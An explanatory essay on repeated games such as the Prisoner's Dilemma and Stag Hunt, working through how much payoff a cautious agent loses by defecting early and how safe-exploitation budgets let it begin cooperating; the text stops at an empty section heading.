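# The Cost of a Cautious Start in Long Repeated Games: When Early Defection Becomes Negligible

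## What game is being played, and what does "safe" mean in it?

In game theory, a repeated game is one that the same players play over and over, remembering the earlier rounds. Memory lets a player answer cooperation with cooperation and betrayal with betrayal. It also lets a player who knows nothing about a new partner refuse to cooperate for a few rounds and begin only when the partner seems likely to reciprocate. This cautious start protects the player from a partner who would exploit early cooperation, but if the partner would have cooperated from the beginning, the player loses the benefits of cooperating in those rounds.

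Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* that this waste hardly matters when the game is long. They had software agents in mind, such as a self-driving car dealing with another company's car, but their argument is about payoffs and would apply to any player.

### Two games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Historians usually credit the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Its name comes from a story about two arrested robbers, each of whom can confess or stay silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also describes it as a trade. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each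 decides alone whether to give theirs to the other. Suppose each values their own cap at 1/4 and the other's at 3/4. Each ends up with 3/4 if both give and 1/4 if both keep. If only one gives, the one who keeps ends up with both caps, worth 1, and the other has nothing.

Those are the payoffs that Roman and colleagues use. In each cell the agent's payoff comes first and the partner's second.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
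|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3/4, 3/4 | 0, 1 |
| Agent defects | 1, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

The agent's four possible payoffs are R = 3/4 for mutual cooperation, P = 1/4 for mutual defection, S = 0 for cooperating against a defector, and T = 1 for defecting against a cooperator. (T never denotes a time.) Whatever the partner does, defecting earns the agent 1/4 more than cooperating and reduces the partner's payoff by 3/4. If both players defect for this reason, each gets 1/4 instead of the 3/4 they would get if both cooperated.

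In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can go after a hare alone. Cooperating means hunting the stag.

| Stag Hunt | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1, 1 | 0, 3/4 |
| Agent defects | 3/4, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

Here R is larger than T, so nobody gains by betraying a cooperator. The only reason to defect is doubt that the partner will cooperate. If the partner cooperates with probability q, a hunter earns q on average by cooperating and 1/4 + q/2 by defecting. The two are equal at q = 1/2, so a hunter should cooperate, which means going for the stag, when the partner is more likely than not to do the same.

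### What repetition adds

A policy in a repeated game is a rule that gives the probability of cooperating in the next round for every possible history of play. "Defect always" and "do what the other player did last time" are both policies. The horizon, n, is the number of rounds. A player's payoff can be measured as the total over all rounds or as the average per round, which is the total divided by n.

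If two rational players know which round is last, they defect in it, because no later rounds remain in which to reward or punish anyone. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can then affect the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. This well-known argument assumes each player is certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain, and so on. An agent that meets a stranger has no such knowledge. People also don't seem to play this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in long games of known length, they behave much as they do in open-ended games until the last few rounds.

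Open-ended games need a different measure of length. Suppose that after every round the game continues with probability δ, the discount factor. The players then reach round t with probability δ^(t−1), and the agent's expected total is

r₁ + δr₂ + δ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are its payoffs round by round. Someone who is sure that the game will never end, but who values each round at δ times the one before it, computes the same sum. John Nash pointed out this equivalence in his comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1−δ), so δ = 0.99 corresponds to a game of about 100 rounds.

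When δ is small, reciprocity gives the agent little reason to cooperate. Against a partner who cooperates until the agent defects and then defects for good, cooperating throughout the Prisoner's Dilemma is worth (3/4)/(1−δ). Defecting throughout is worth 1 in the first round and 1/4 in each later one, for a total of 1 + (δ/4)/(1−δ). Cooperating is worth more only if δ is above 1/3. This condition is easy to meet, since at δ = 1/3 the game lasts a round and a half on average.

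### The payoff a player can guarantee

How badly can things go? The security value, v, is the largest average payoff a player can guarantee whatever the other player does:

v = max over the agent's policies of (min over the partner's policies of the agent's expected payoff).

Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, use the term "security value", with "maximin payoff" as a synonym. Roman and colleagues call the same quantity the minimax value.

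In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the agent cooperates with probability α. Its expected payoff is (3/4)α + (1−α) = 1 − α/4 against a cooperator and (1−α)/4 against a defector. The second is lower for every α, so the defector is the worst case, and the agent maximizes its worst-case payoff by setting α = 0. This gives a security value of v = 1/4, the same as P. In the Stag Hunt, the expected payoff is 3/4 + α/4 against a cooperator and again (1−α)/4 against a defector. The security value is therefore also 1/4, and only defecting with certainty guarantees it.

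A policy is safe if its expected payoff is at least v against every opponent, and ε-safe if it is at least v − ε. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) introduced ε-safe strategies for programs that act on a model of their opponent, because such a program can lose heavily when the opponent does not fit the model. In one round of either game above, cooperating with probability α can lower the expected payoff to α(P−S) = α/4 below v. An agent that accepts ε = 0.01 may therefore cooperate with probability at most 0.04. At ε = 1/4 every policy is ε-safe, since no payoff is lower than 0.

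Over many rounds, it matters whether ε limits the total shortfall or the average shortfall per round. In the theorem of Roman and colleagues, it limits the total, so the expected payoff over the whole game is at least nv − ε. The safety criterion of Powers and Shoham requires the *average* payoff to come within ε of v (with high probability, after a learning period). In a game of 100 rounds with ε = 0.01, the agent's total can fall short by 0.01 under the first guarantee and by 1 under the second, which is enough to allow four acts of cooperation with a defector.

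Protecting the security value makes sense in a zero-sum game such as poker, where the opponent's gain is the agent's loss and a good opponent tries to minimise the agent's payoff. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it may not suit the Stag Hunt, where a rational partner may be happy to see the other hunter do well. McCracken and Bowling similarly argue that a player who always assumes a perfect enemy can settle for much less than the game and the actual opponent would allow. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) makes the milder assumption that the other player tries to do harm with some fixed probability and otherwise plays a best response. If the partner in the Stag Hunt above would otherwise hunt the stag, the agent should cooperate as long as the probability of malice is below one half. An agent that insists on its full security value refuses to cooperate even when that probability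 is one in a thousand.

"Safe" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. It means only that the agent's own payoff has a floor. An agent that always defects is perfectly safe, even though it leaves a cooperative partner with 0. Research on zero-sum games still uses the word this way. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) built a poker-playing agent to win as much as it can from weak opponents. They count it as safe because it adopts a strategy only after checking that no opponent could push its expected loss per hand beyond a set budget. Its actual winnings still vary with the cards.

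The floor can also be low. Roman and colleagues concede that their method does not stop a partner from taking an unfair share, provided the agent still gets more than v. Suppose the agent always cooperates and the partner cooperates 40% of the time. The agent then averages 0.3 per round and the partner averages 0.9. The partner is plainly exploiting the agent, but the agent still gets more than its security value of 0.25.

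### Four partners

What a cautious start costs depends on who is on the other side. Four simple partners cover much of the ground:

- Always-defect and always-cooperate do what their names say and ignore the agent's moves.
- Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the agent's previous move.
- Grim trigger cooperates until the agent defects once, then defects for ever.

Tit-for-tat became famous through two tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the early 1980s between computer programs playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It won both, the second against a field of sixty-three entrants who had all seen the results of the first. Its reputation has slipped since then. In a rerun twenty years later, under nearly the same rules, it came fourteenth out of fifty. It is still a standard test of whether an agent can get along with a reciprocator.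 *In Trust We Survive* (2026), for example, tests a learning agent against tit-for-tat, always-defect and other strategies. The agent begins with moderate trust, loses some early rounds to always-defect and then stops cooperating, which is roughly the reverse of a cautious start.

Suppose an agent plays five rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting (D) in the first two and cooperating (C) in the last three, whatever its opponent does.

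| Partner | Partner's moves | Agent's payoffs | Total | Total if the agent always cooperates | Total if the agent always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | D D D D D | 1/4, 1/4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Always-cooperate | C C C C C | 1, 1, 3/4, 3/4, 3/4 | 4.25 | 3.75 | 5 |
| Tit-for-tat | C D D C C | 1, 1/4, 0, 3/4, 3/4 | 2.75 | 3.75 | 2 |
| Grim trigger | C D D D D | 1, 1/4, 0, 0, 0 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 2 |

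Against tit-for-tat, defecting in the first two rounds lowers the agent's total payoff by 1 compared with cooperating throughout. Part of that loss comes in round 3, when tit-for-tat defects in response to the agent's defection in round 2. The agent has to cooperate in that round anyway to get tit-for-tat to cooperate again. If it waited for tit-for-tat to cooperate first, both would defect for the rest of the game.

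The moves also show how little an agent learns by defecting. It can identify always-defect in round 1 and always-cooperate in round 2, when always-cooperate still cooperates despite the agent's defection. But tit-for-tat and grim trigger make identical moves until round 4, the first round that the agent's own cooperation can affect. If the agent instead cooperates in every round, it can't distinguish always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger at all. Powers and Shoham conclude in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory* that no learning policy can do as well as possible against both grim trigger and always-cooperate. The policy must defect at least once to tell them apart, and after that grim trigger never cooperates again.

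### The conflict in the first round

The agent chooses its first move before it has seen its partner play. If it cooperates with probability α and the partner is a defector, it loses α(P−S), or α/4, in expectation. If it defects and the partner is tit-for-tat, it gains 1/4 immediately but loses the partner's cooperation in the next round, which would have been worth 3/4. Lowering α reduces the expected loss against a defector but increases the expected loss against tit-for-tat, so the agent cannot avoid both.

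Roman and colleagues study a more demanding partner than tit-for-tat. It defects in the first round and cooperates afterwards only if the agent has cooperated first. An agent that insists on perfect safety (ε = 0) has to set α = 0, so it never cooperates first. The partner therefore keeps defecting, and both earn 1/4 in every round. They cannot earn close to 3/4 per round unless one of them takes a risk first.

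They claim that a small risk is enough. An ε-safe agent can cooperate only with a low probability at first, but by a theorem about how the returns on such risks build up, it can raise that probability until it cooperates with certainty. It therefore gives up performance only in the early rounds, when it probably did not cooperate, and they write that this loss "over the long run is a negligible fraction of overall performance".

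In the five-round game with tit-for-tat, the agent loses 1 out of 3.75, and that fraction, more than a quarter, is not negligible. The claim therefore holds only if the game is long and the partner still responds when the agent starts to cooperate. Grim trigger fails the second condition because it never cooperates again after a single defection.

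## How fast does the lost share shrink as the game gets longer?

An agent that defects against tit-for-tat for the first k rounds and then cooperates loses an amount that depends on k but not on the length of the game. The lost share is that amount divided by the total reward the agent could have had with the same partner, which grows in proportion to the game's length. A game ten times as long therefore has a lost share a tenth as large.

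### The loss, round by round

An agent that cooperates with tit-for-tat from the start earns R in every round, or nR in total. The comparison below between this agent and the cautious one holds for any game longer than k rounds.

| Round | Agent | Tit-for-tat | Agent's payoff | Loss compared with R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | C | T = 1 | R−T = −1/4 |
| 2 to k (each) | D | D | P = 1/4 | R−P = 1/2 |
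| k+1 | C | D | S = 0 | R−S = 3/4 |
| k+2 to n (each) | C | C | R = 3/4 | 0 |

The losses add up to

(R−T) + (k−1)(R−P) + (R−S) = k(R−P) + (R+P−S−T).

The first term on the right is the agent's loss of R−P for each of its k defections. The second corrects for round 1, where the agent earns T instead of P because tit-for-tat is still cooperating, and round k+1, where it earns S instead of R because tit-for-tat is still retaliating. In our Prisoner's Dilemma, the extra 3/4 in round 1 cancels the missing 3/4 in round k+1, so the loss is exactly k/2. In the Stag Hunt they don't cancel, and ten opening defections reduce the agent's total payoff by 8 instead of 7.5.

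An agent that knew which round was last could gain another 1/4 by defecting in it. The cautious agent could do the same, so the difference between the two would still be k/2. The lost share does not include the partner's loss, which is also k/2.

Dividing by nR gives a lost share of (k/2)/(3n/4) = 2k/(3n). For k = 10:

| Rounds (n) | Attainable reward | Loss | Lost share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 5 | 33% |
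| 100 | 75 | 5 | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 750 | 5 | 0.67% |
| 10,000 | 7,500 | 5 | 0.067% |

To keep the lost share below 1%, the game has to be about 67 times as long as the cautious start.

When both players are cautious, 100 rounds can be far too few to make the loss negligible. Roman and colleagues trained agents with their method and had them play 100 rounds of this Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. Each agent scored 34.12 on average, out of the 75 that steady cooperation would have earned. That is a loss of 55%, as much as a player would lose by opening with 82 defections against tit-for-tat. The agents' cooperation rate was low but rising, so a longer game might well have reduced the lost share, but the experiment stopped at 100 rounds.

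### When nobody knows how long the game will last

Suppose instead that the game continues after each round with probability δ. Round t then has weight δ^(t−1), and the first k rounds carry a fraction 1−δ^k of the total weight. Charging R−P for each of them gives

lost share ≈ (1−δ^k)(R−P)/R.

This is only approximate, because the gain in round 1 and the repair in round k+1 no longer cancel. The repair comes later and so weighs less. Against tit-for-tat, with our payoffs, the exact share is (1−δ^k)(δ−1/3). For k = 10:

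| δ | Expected rounds | Chance that the game ends before the agent first cooperates | Lost share, approximate | Lost share, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 65% | 43% | 37% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.6% | 6.4% | 6.3% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.66% | 0.66% |

For δ close to 1, 1−δ^k is about k(1−δ), so the formula is approximately 2k/(3n), with n now the expected number of rounds. At δ = 0.9 the two formulas give different results, because most games end while the agent is still defecting.

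If δ stays fixed, lengthening the game eventually stops reducing the lost share. Suppose an agent values each round at 0.99 of the one before, in a game that is certain to last a million rounds. The first hundred rounds carry 63% of the total weight, and round 1,000 has less than a twenty-thousandth of the weight of round 1. By the approximate formula, the lost share would be about 10% if the game stopped after 100 rounds and 6.4% if it stopped after 1,000. It is still 6.4% after a million rounds, and only a δ closer to 1 can reduce it further.

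It therefore matters where δ comes from. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) separates discount factors that belong to the environment, such as an interest rate or the chance that somebody shuts the robot down, from artificial ones that programmers add for mathematical convenience, for instance to keep an infinite sum finite. The 6.4% is a real loss if δ belongs to the environment, but if δ is artificial, the figure depends on a setting that somebody picked for other reasons. Roman and colleagues, for example, used a discount factor of 0.9 when they simulated games of 100 rounds. In such a game, ten opening defections against tit-for-tat would lower the undiscounted score by 6.7% but the discounted score by 37%.

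### How long a start can a long game afford?

So far k has been the same in every game. A designer might prefer a longer test in a longer game, because misjudging the partner would lose more payoff. Suppose that each extra round of caution halved the chance of misjudging the partner, and that a misjudgement lost 1/2 in every round of the game. The expected loss would be k/2 + (n/2)·2^(−k), which is smallest when k is slightly below log₂ n. The best test would last about 13 rounds in a game of 10,000 rounds and about 19 in a game of a million.

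The lost share 2k/(3n) goes to zero whenever k grows more slowly than n:

| Cautious start (k) | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7% | 0.067% | 0.00067% |
| log₂ n, rounded up | 4.7% | 0.093% | 0.0013% |
| √n | 6.7% | 0.67% | 0.067% |
| n/10 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

When k = √n, the lost share shrinks toward zero even though the loss itself grows, from 5 to 50 to 500. Some learning methods guarantee only that the loss grows no faster than n^(2/3), so the game may have to be a thousand times longer for the share to fall tenfold. If an agent spends a fixed fraction of the game on caution, the share doesn't shrink at all. For example, an agent that defects for the first tenth of the game loses 6.7% however long the game lasts.

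Roman and colleagues claim the most favourable of these cases. In their theorem, the number of cautious rounds depends on how much risk the agent accepts, but it stops depending on the game's length, n, once the game is long enough.

### When some rounds matter more than others

All of this assumes that every round is worth the same. Real partnerships often aren't like that: the first meeting may settle the price, or the first order may be a small sample. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the stakes, which multiply all the payoffs in a round. The loss against tit-for-tat becomes

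½(w₁ + … + w_k) + ¾(w_{k+1} − w₁).

With equal stakes, this is k/2 again. The four versions of the game below each have 100 rounds, with stakes of 1 in rounds 11 to 100.

| Stakes in rounds 1–10 | Opening defections | Loss | Attainable reward | Lost share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 75 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 10 | 43.25 | 142.5 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.175 | 68.25 | 1.7% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.45 | 68.25 | 0.7% |

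The last two rows differ by a single defection, yet the loss more than halves. The agent that defects ten times starts cooperating in round 11, after the stakes have gone up, and loses 0.75 in that round alone. It would do better to start cooperating before the stakes rise, when a rebuff does less harm.

When early rounds carry high stakes, the lost share may not shrink toward zero as the game gets longer. For example, if the first ten rounds always carry half the total stakes, divided equally among them, the lost share stays near 28% no matter how many rounds follow.

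One condition covers all these cases: for a fixed k, the lost share goes to zero whenever the "impatience" of the weights on the rounds does. *General limit value in Dynamic Programming* (2013) defines impatience, for any weights that add up to 1, as their total variation, the sum of the sizes of the changes from one round to the next. The impatience is 1/n for n equal rounds and 1−δ for discounting. Because the weights must eventually fall to zero, no single round can weigh more than the impatience. The cautious start loses at most R in each of k+1 rounds, so the lost share is at most k+1 times the impatience. For ten defections in 100 equal rounds, this bound is 11%, while the true value is 6.7%.

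Players can also choose how to divide the stakes between rounds. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018), in *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own*, ran a two-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs four times ours. The total stakes were fixed. In some sessions a computer drew the split between rounds at random, and in others the players proposed it. Either way, pairs earned the most on average with 40% of the stakes in the first round and 60% in the second. Players who could choose moved towards that split with experience, and they earned more from it than players who got the same split from the computer.

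The authors' explanation is that a small first round makes cooperation less risky, while the larger second round makes the partner's goodwill more valuable. But if the second round is too large, it tempts people to defect. Stakes therefore affect both how people behave and how much payoff a given behaviour loses, and the formula above captures only the lost payoff. We also can't learn much about long games from two rounds. *Starting Small and Commitment*, a theoretical paper, models a long partnership in which the two sides set the stakes together, and finds that they generally start low and let the stakes grow. Partners of the cooperative type can then work together however pessimistic they were about each other at first.

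### A small share of what?

An agent that defects in the first ten rounds against tit-for-tat loses 5 units of payoff, whether the game lasts 100 rounds or 10,000. If each unit is worth a million dollars, the agent loses five million dollars in either game. The loss is a smaller share of the longer game's total payoff only because that total is larger.

Whether the five million counts depends on how one ranks policies. Endless games are commonly ranked by the long-run average, which is the limit of the average payoff per round as n grows. Against tit-for-tat this is 3/4 for every k, so an agent that defects a million times before it cooperates ties with one that never defects. Rubinstein (1979), in *Equilibrium in Supergames with the Overtaking Criterion*, objected that the average ignores any finite stretch of time, and studied the overtaking criterion instead. Under this criterion, one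 stream of payoffs is better than another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead by more than some fixed positive amount. For k = 10, the cautious agent is 1/4 ahead after round 1, 1/4 behind after round 2, and exactly 5 behind from round 11 onwards, so the agent that cooperates at once ranks higher.

Under the overtaking criterion, one extra unit in round 1 makes a payoff stream better, but any permanent increase, however small, still outweighs it. Rubinstein shows that no single numerical score can express such a ranking.

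The choice of criterion also affects which arrangements can last. Suppose the agent always cooperates and the partner cooperates a third of the time, so the agent averages 1/4, its security value. The agent would gain 1/4 by defecting once. The partner's worst punishment is to defect forever, which still leaves the agent with 1/4 per round. An agent that cares only about the long-run average gains nothing by defecting, so the arrangement can last. Under the overtaking criterion, the one-time gain counts, so the agent defects.

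The overtaking criterion sometimes can't rank two strategies. Suppose one agent alternates D, C, D, C against tit-for-tat, and another alternates C, D, C, D. The first earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, while the second earns 3/4, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The second agent's total is 1/4 behind after every odd round and 3/4 ahead after every even one, so neither overtakes the other. *Average* overtaking ranks them by averaging the lead over time, which puts the second agent ahead by 1/4. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2017) derives this criterion from axioms about preferences, and notes that the plain average fails to separate streams that a decision maker might find very different.

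Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn policies from rewards, measure the same thing as "bias", the total amount by which a policy's rewards exceed or fall short of its long-run average. In our example the bias is −k/2, so ten opening defections give a bias of −5. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, show why a designer might consider bias. Their basic algorithm learns policies with the best possible long-run average, but those policies can earn poor rewards early on, since poor early rewards don't lower that average. Two refinements, one aimed at bias, consistently improved early rewards in their tests.

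A discount factor δ close to 1 also breaks ties between policies. Cooperating from the first round is the best policy against tit-for-tat for every δ above 1/3. But Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a computer's limited precision can hide the difference between policies again if δ is too close to 1.

The average is enough when the agent has one long partnership, the rounds matter roughly equally, and the policies differ in what they earn in the long run, because a better average soon outweighs any opening. The amount also matters when the candidates tie on the average, when a single round can do serious harm, or when the agent will meet many partners. Since no real game is infinite, a designer who has an estimate of n can skip both criteria and compare k/2 with 3n/4 directly.

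### What the loss depends on

Besides the length of the game, the loss depends on the length of the cautious start, on how the partner reacts to it, and on how often the agent goes through it. Let f be the number of rounds in which the partner keeps defecting after the agent has begun to cooperate, and let m be the number of fresh starts within the n rounds. If the partner otherwise behaves like tit-for-tat, and every fresh start leaves time for peace to return, the lost share is

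m(2k/3 + f − 1)/n.

Tit-for-tat has f = 1, so with k = 10, n = 10,000 and a single start, the lost share is 0.067%. A partner that keeps retaliating for 1,000 rounds raises it to 10%. The formula doesn't apply to a partner that never forgives, because the loss grows with the length of the game. Even with a forgiving partner, a hundred fresh starts raise the share to 6.7%, the same as one start in a 100-round game.

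## How can a policy begin to cooperate without giving up its guarantee?

A cautious start loses little in a long game only if the agent eventually cooperates, and a safety guarantee can prevent it from cooperating. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example (R = 3/4, P = 1/4, S = 0, T = 1), cooperating with probability α risks an expected shortfall of α/4. The agent's risk budget b is the expected shortfall that its guarantee still allows, so it can cooperate with probability at most 4b. A perfectly safe agent begins with b = 0 and therefore has to start by defecting.

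The guarantee covers the agent's total payoff over the whole game, so if the partner's play lifts the agent above its security value in one round, the agent can risk that surplus by cooperating in a later one.

### Risking what the opponent has given

The rule for using that surplus comes from research on poker and other zero-sum games. A poker program that plays an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average, whoever it plays, but it may win less from a weak opponent than a program that adapts to the opponent's mistakes. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm (2015) showed that a program can adapt in this way without putting its security value at risk when the opponent gives gifts. They had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, as Jeary and Turrini (2023) recount in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*.

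A gift is the expected payoff an agent gets above its security value because of how its opponent plays. Safe exploitation is possible when the agent has an equilibrium strategy to which the opponent's strategy is not a best response. By playing that equilibrium strategy, the agent can get more than its security value without putting that value at risk.

Some games, such as matching pennies, have no gifts. Each player shows heads or tails, and the agent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. The only equilibrium strategy is to show each side with probability 1/2. That strategy earns 0 on average against every opponent, even one who always shows heads, so the agent can't build up a surplus without first taking a risk.

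Now suppose the opponent has a third option, to pass and pay the agent 1/2. Passing is a mistake against the equilibrium strategy, and it creates a budget. The rule that Ganzfried and Sandholm named "risk what you've won in expectation" works like this:

1. Start with a budget of zero.
2. Among all strategies whose worst-case expected payoff is no further below the security value than the current budget, play the one that does best against the current model of the opponent.
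3. Observe the opponent's move and work out what the strategy just played earns against that move on average.
4. Add this average to the budget, subtract the security value, update the model and repeat.

In the four rounds below, the agent's model predicts that the opponent will show heads. The security value is 0.

| Round | Budget before | Agent's probability of heads | Opponent's move | Expected payoff | Budget after |
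|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | Heads | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | Pass | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 3/4 | Heads | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Tails | −1 | 0 |

In round 4 the model is wrong, and the agent loses its entire budget but no more. The agent never plays a strategy that could lose more than its current budget, so the budget never falls below zero. By construction, the budget after n rounds equals the agent's expected total payoff minus n times the security value v, so the expected total is at least nv. This guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or the opponent changes how it plays.

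### Why the budget ignores luck

Step 3 counts what the agent's strategy earns on average rather than what the agent happened to receive, because an agent can win by luck when the opponent has given it nothing.

In ordinary matching pennies, an agent that treats its actual winnings as budget can fall short of its guarantee. It plays the equilibrium in round 1 and is equally likely to win or lose 1. After a win, it believes it can safely show heads for certain, but an opponent who foresees this shows tails and takes the 1 back. After a loss, it returns to the equilibrium, which earns 0 on average, so it remains 1 behind on average. Over the two rounds, it therefore loses 1/2 on average.

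The same error can arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent with a budget of ε = 0.01 might cooperate with probability 0.04 against a partner who always defects. It should deduct the expected loss of 0.01 for that round whether or not it actually cooperates, which uses up the budget. If it deducted a loss only when it cooperated, it would usually deduct nothing and try again with the same probability. Over 100 rounds it would almost certainly cooperate once, and its expected loss would be 0.246, nearly 25 times its budget.

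In poker, step 3 is harder because one hand shows only a small part of the opponent's strategy. The method that Jeary and Turrini describe credits the agent with what its strategy would earn against the most damaging opponent consistent with the moves and cards observed in that hand. The budget therefore can't overestimate the gifts, though it may underestimate them.

### What carries over to games where both can gain

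Ganzfried and Sandholm proved their result for zero-sum games, but the bookkeeping uses only the agent's own payoffs and its security value, so the guarantee also holds in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, the agent receives a gift of T−P = 3/4 each time it defects while the partner cooperates. Cooperating with certainty against a defector loses 1/4, so one gift offsets three such losses. In the Stag Hunt the gift is 1/2, enough to offset two.

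Against tit-for-tat, a perfectly safe agent can begin to cooperate in round 2:

| Round | Budget before | Agent | Tit-for-tat | Agent's payoff | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | D | C | 1 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 3/4 | C | D | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | C | C | 3/4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | C | C | 3/4 | 3/2 |

From round 3 on, the budget grows by R−P = 1/2 each round. The agent has defected once (k = 1), so it loses k/2 = 1/2, or 0.67% of the attainable reward in a game of 100 rounds. Against an opponent that always defects, the agent never receives a gift, so it keeps defecting and earns exactly its security value.

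In poker, a gift is a mistake because the opponent loses whatever the agent gains, and a competent opponent soon stops making it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner who cooperates gives up 1/4 in that round to give the agent 3/4, and may do so deliberately, hoping for cooperation in return. Both players' budgets can then grow at once, which is impossible in a zero-sum game.

The original rule also gives the agent no reason to cooperate. Step 2 looks for the best response in the current round, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is always to defect, so an agent that followed the rule literally would build up a budget and never use it. The agent also needs to believe that its own cooperation affects what the partner does later, and Roman and colleagues work out how strong that belief must be. With these payoffs, cooperating once lowers the agent's payoff by 1/4, and each extra act of cooperation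 by the partner raises it by 3/4. In a game of 100 undiscounted rounds, cooperating in round 1 is worthwhile if it raises the partner's probability of cooperating in each later round by more than 1/297, about a third of a percentage point.

Damer and Gini built a method for general two-player games that takes a prediction of the opponent's behaviour, the agent's confidence in that prediction and a safety margin. It then searches for a strategy that does well if the prediction is right, still performs acceptably if the opponent instead plays a best response to the agent, and limits the loss in the worst case.

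### Two perfectly safe players

Tit-for-tat gets the perfectly safe agent started because it cooperates first. When both players are perfectly safe, neither can.

An agent loses 1/4 each time it cooperates with a partner who always defects, and no later gift makes up for the loss. A policy that guarantees nv in total must therefore defect until the partner has cooperated. If both players follow such policies, both defect in round 1. Each receives P = 1/4, exactly the security value, so neither has received a gift and both budgets stay at zero. They therefore defect again in round 2 and in every later round.

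| Rounds (n) | Each player earns | Steady cooperation would earn | Lost share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 75 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 7,500 | 67% |
| 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 750,000 | 67% |

The players lose the entire gain from cooperation, however long the game is. The cautious start lasts for the whole game, so k = n in the formula 2k/(3n). Two perfectly safe poker players also get exactly their security values, but they miss no joint gain, because a zero-sum game has none.

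### Ways out of the deadlock

One player has to risk losing P−S = 1/4 by cooperating first. If that player cooperates just once while the other defects, the defector gains an extra 3/4, which is enough to cover the 1/4 the defector would risk by cooperating in return.

The agent could accept a small positive ε. Allowing some exposure can pay off handsomely even outside repeated play: *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026), which tests its algorithm on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, reports that the players' joint welfare rose from 0.4 to 1.0 when the exploitability it allowed rose from 0 to 0.1. (Exploitability there means how much a player could gain by deviating.)

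In the deadlock, however, a small ε may achieve little. While the partner keeps defecting, the agent's probabilities of cooperating in each round can add up to at most 4ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent has at most a 4% chance of ever cooperating, however long the game lasts and however it spreads the risk. If the partner won't cooperate until the agent does, the deadlock has at least a 96% chance of lasting the whole game. The agent can be certain of breaking it only if ε reaches 1/4. In a game of 100 rounds, 1/4 is 1% of the 25 that a perfectly safe agent can guarantee.

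Roman and colleagues get more out of a small ε because their agent believes the partner can see its *intended* probability of cooperating, not just its move. To such a partner, a 4% chance of cooperation is already worth 0.03, three times what the agent risked, and repeated exchanges like this can make both budgets grow. Whether a small ε is enough therefore depends heavily on what the partner can observe.

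The agent's budget could also grow during the game. McCracken and Bowling's method, as Jeary and Turrini describe it, adds a small amount before every round, for example β/t in round t. The additions shrink fast enough that their average goes to zero, so the agent still gets its security value per round in the limit. But their total grows without bound, so the method guarantees nothing about the total payoff in a finite game, which Jeary and Turrini consider its main theoretical drawback. Cooperation can also take a long time to begin. With β = 0.01, an agent that uses each addition immediately has a 19% chance of having cooperated within 100 rounds and a 32% chance within 10,000. It would need about 18 million rounds for a 50% chance.

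A constant allowance lets an agent start cooperating much sooner. An agent that may fall short by 0.01 points in *every* round first cooperates after 25 rounds on average, and loses 1 point every 100 rounds to a partner who always defects.

Accidental cooperation can have the same effect. Suppose each player cooperates by mistake in 1% of rounds. The first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average, by which time each player has lost about 25 compared with steady cooperation. That is a third of the attainable reward in a game of 100 rounds, but only 0.33% in a game of 10,000. These players aren't perfectly safe, because against always-defect they lose 0.0025 per round, or 25 over 10,000 rounds, so no fixed ε bounds their total loss in games of every length.

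Finally, the partner may cooperate first, as tit-for-tat does. The agent then keeps its perfect guarantee and loses only 1/2. The partner takes the risk instead. Tit-for-tat falls 1/4 below its security value against always-defect because it cooperates once before it learns who it is playing. A designer can't count on this for every agent, since two agents that each wait for the other to cooperate first remain in the deadlock.

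### When the safe strategy is itself imperfect

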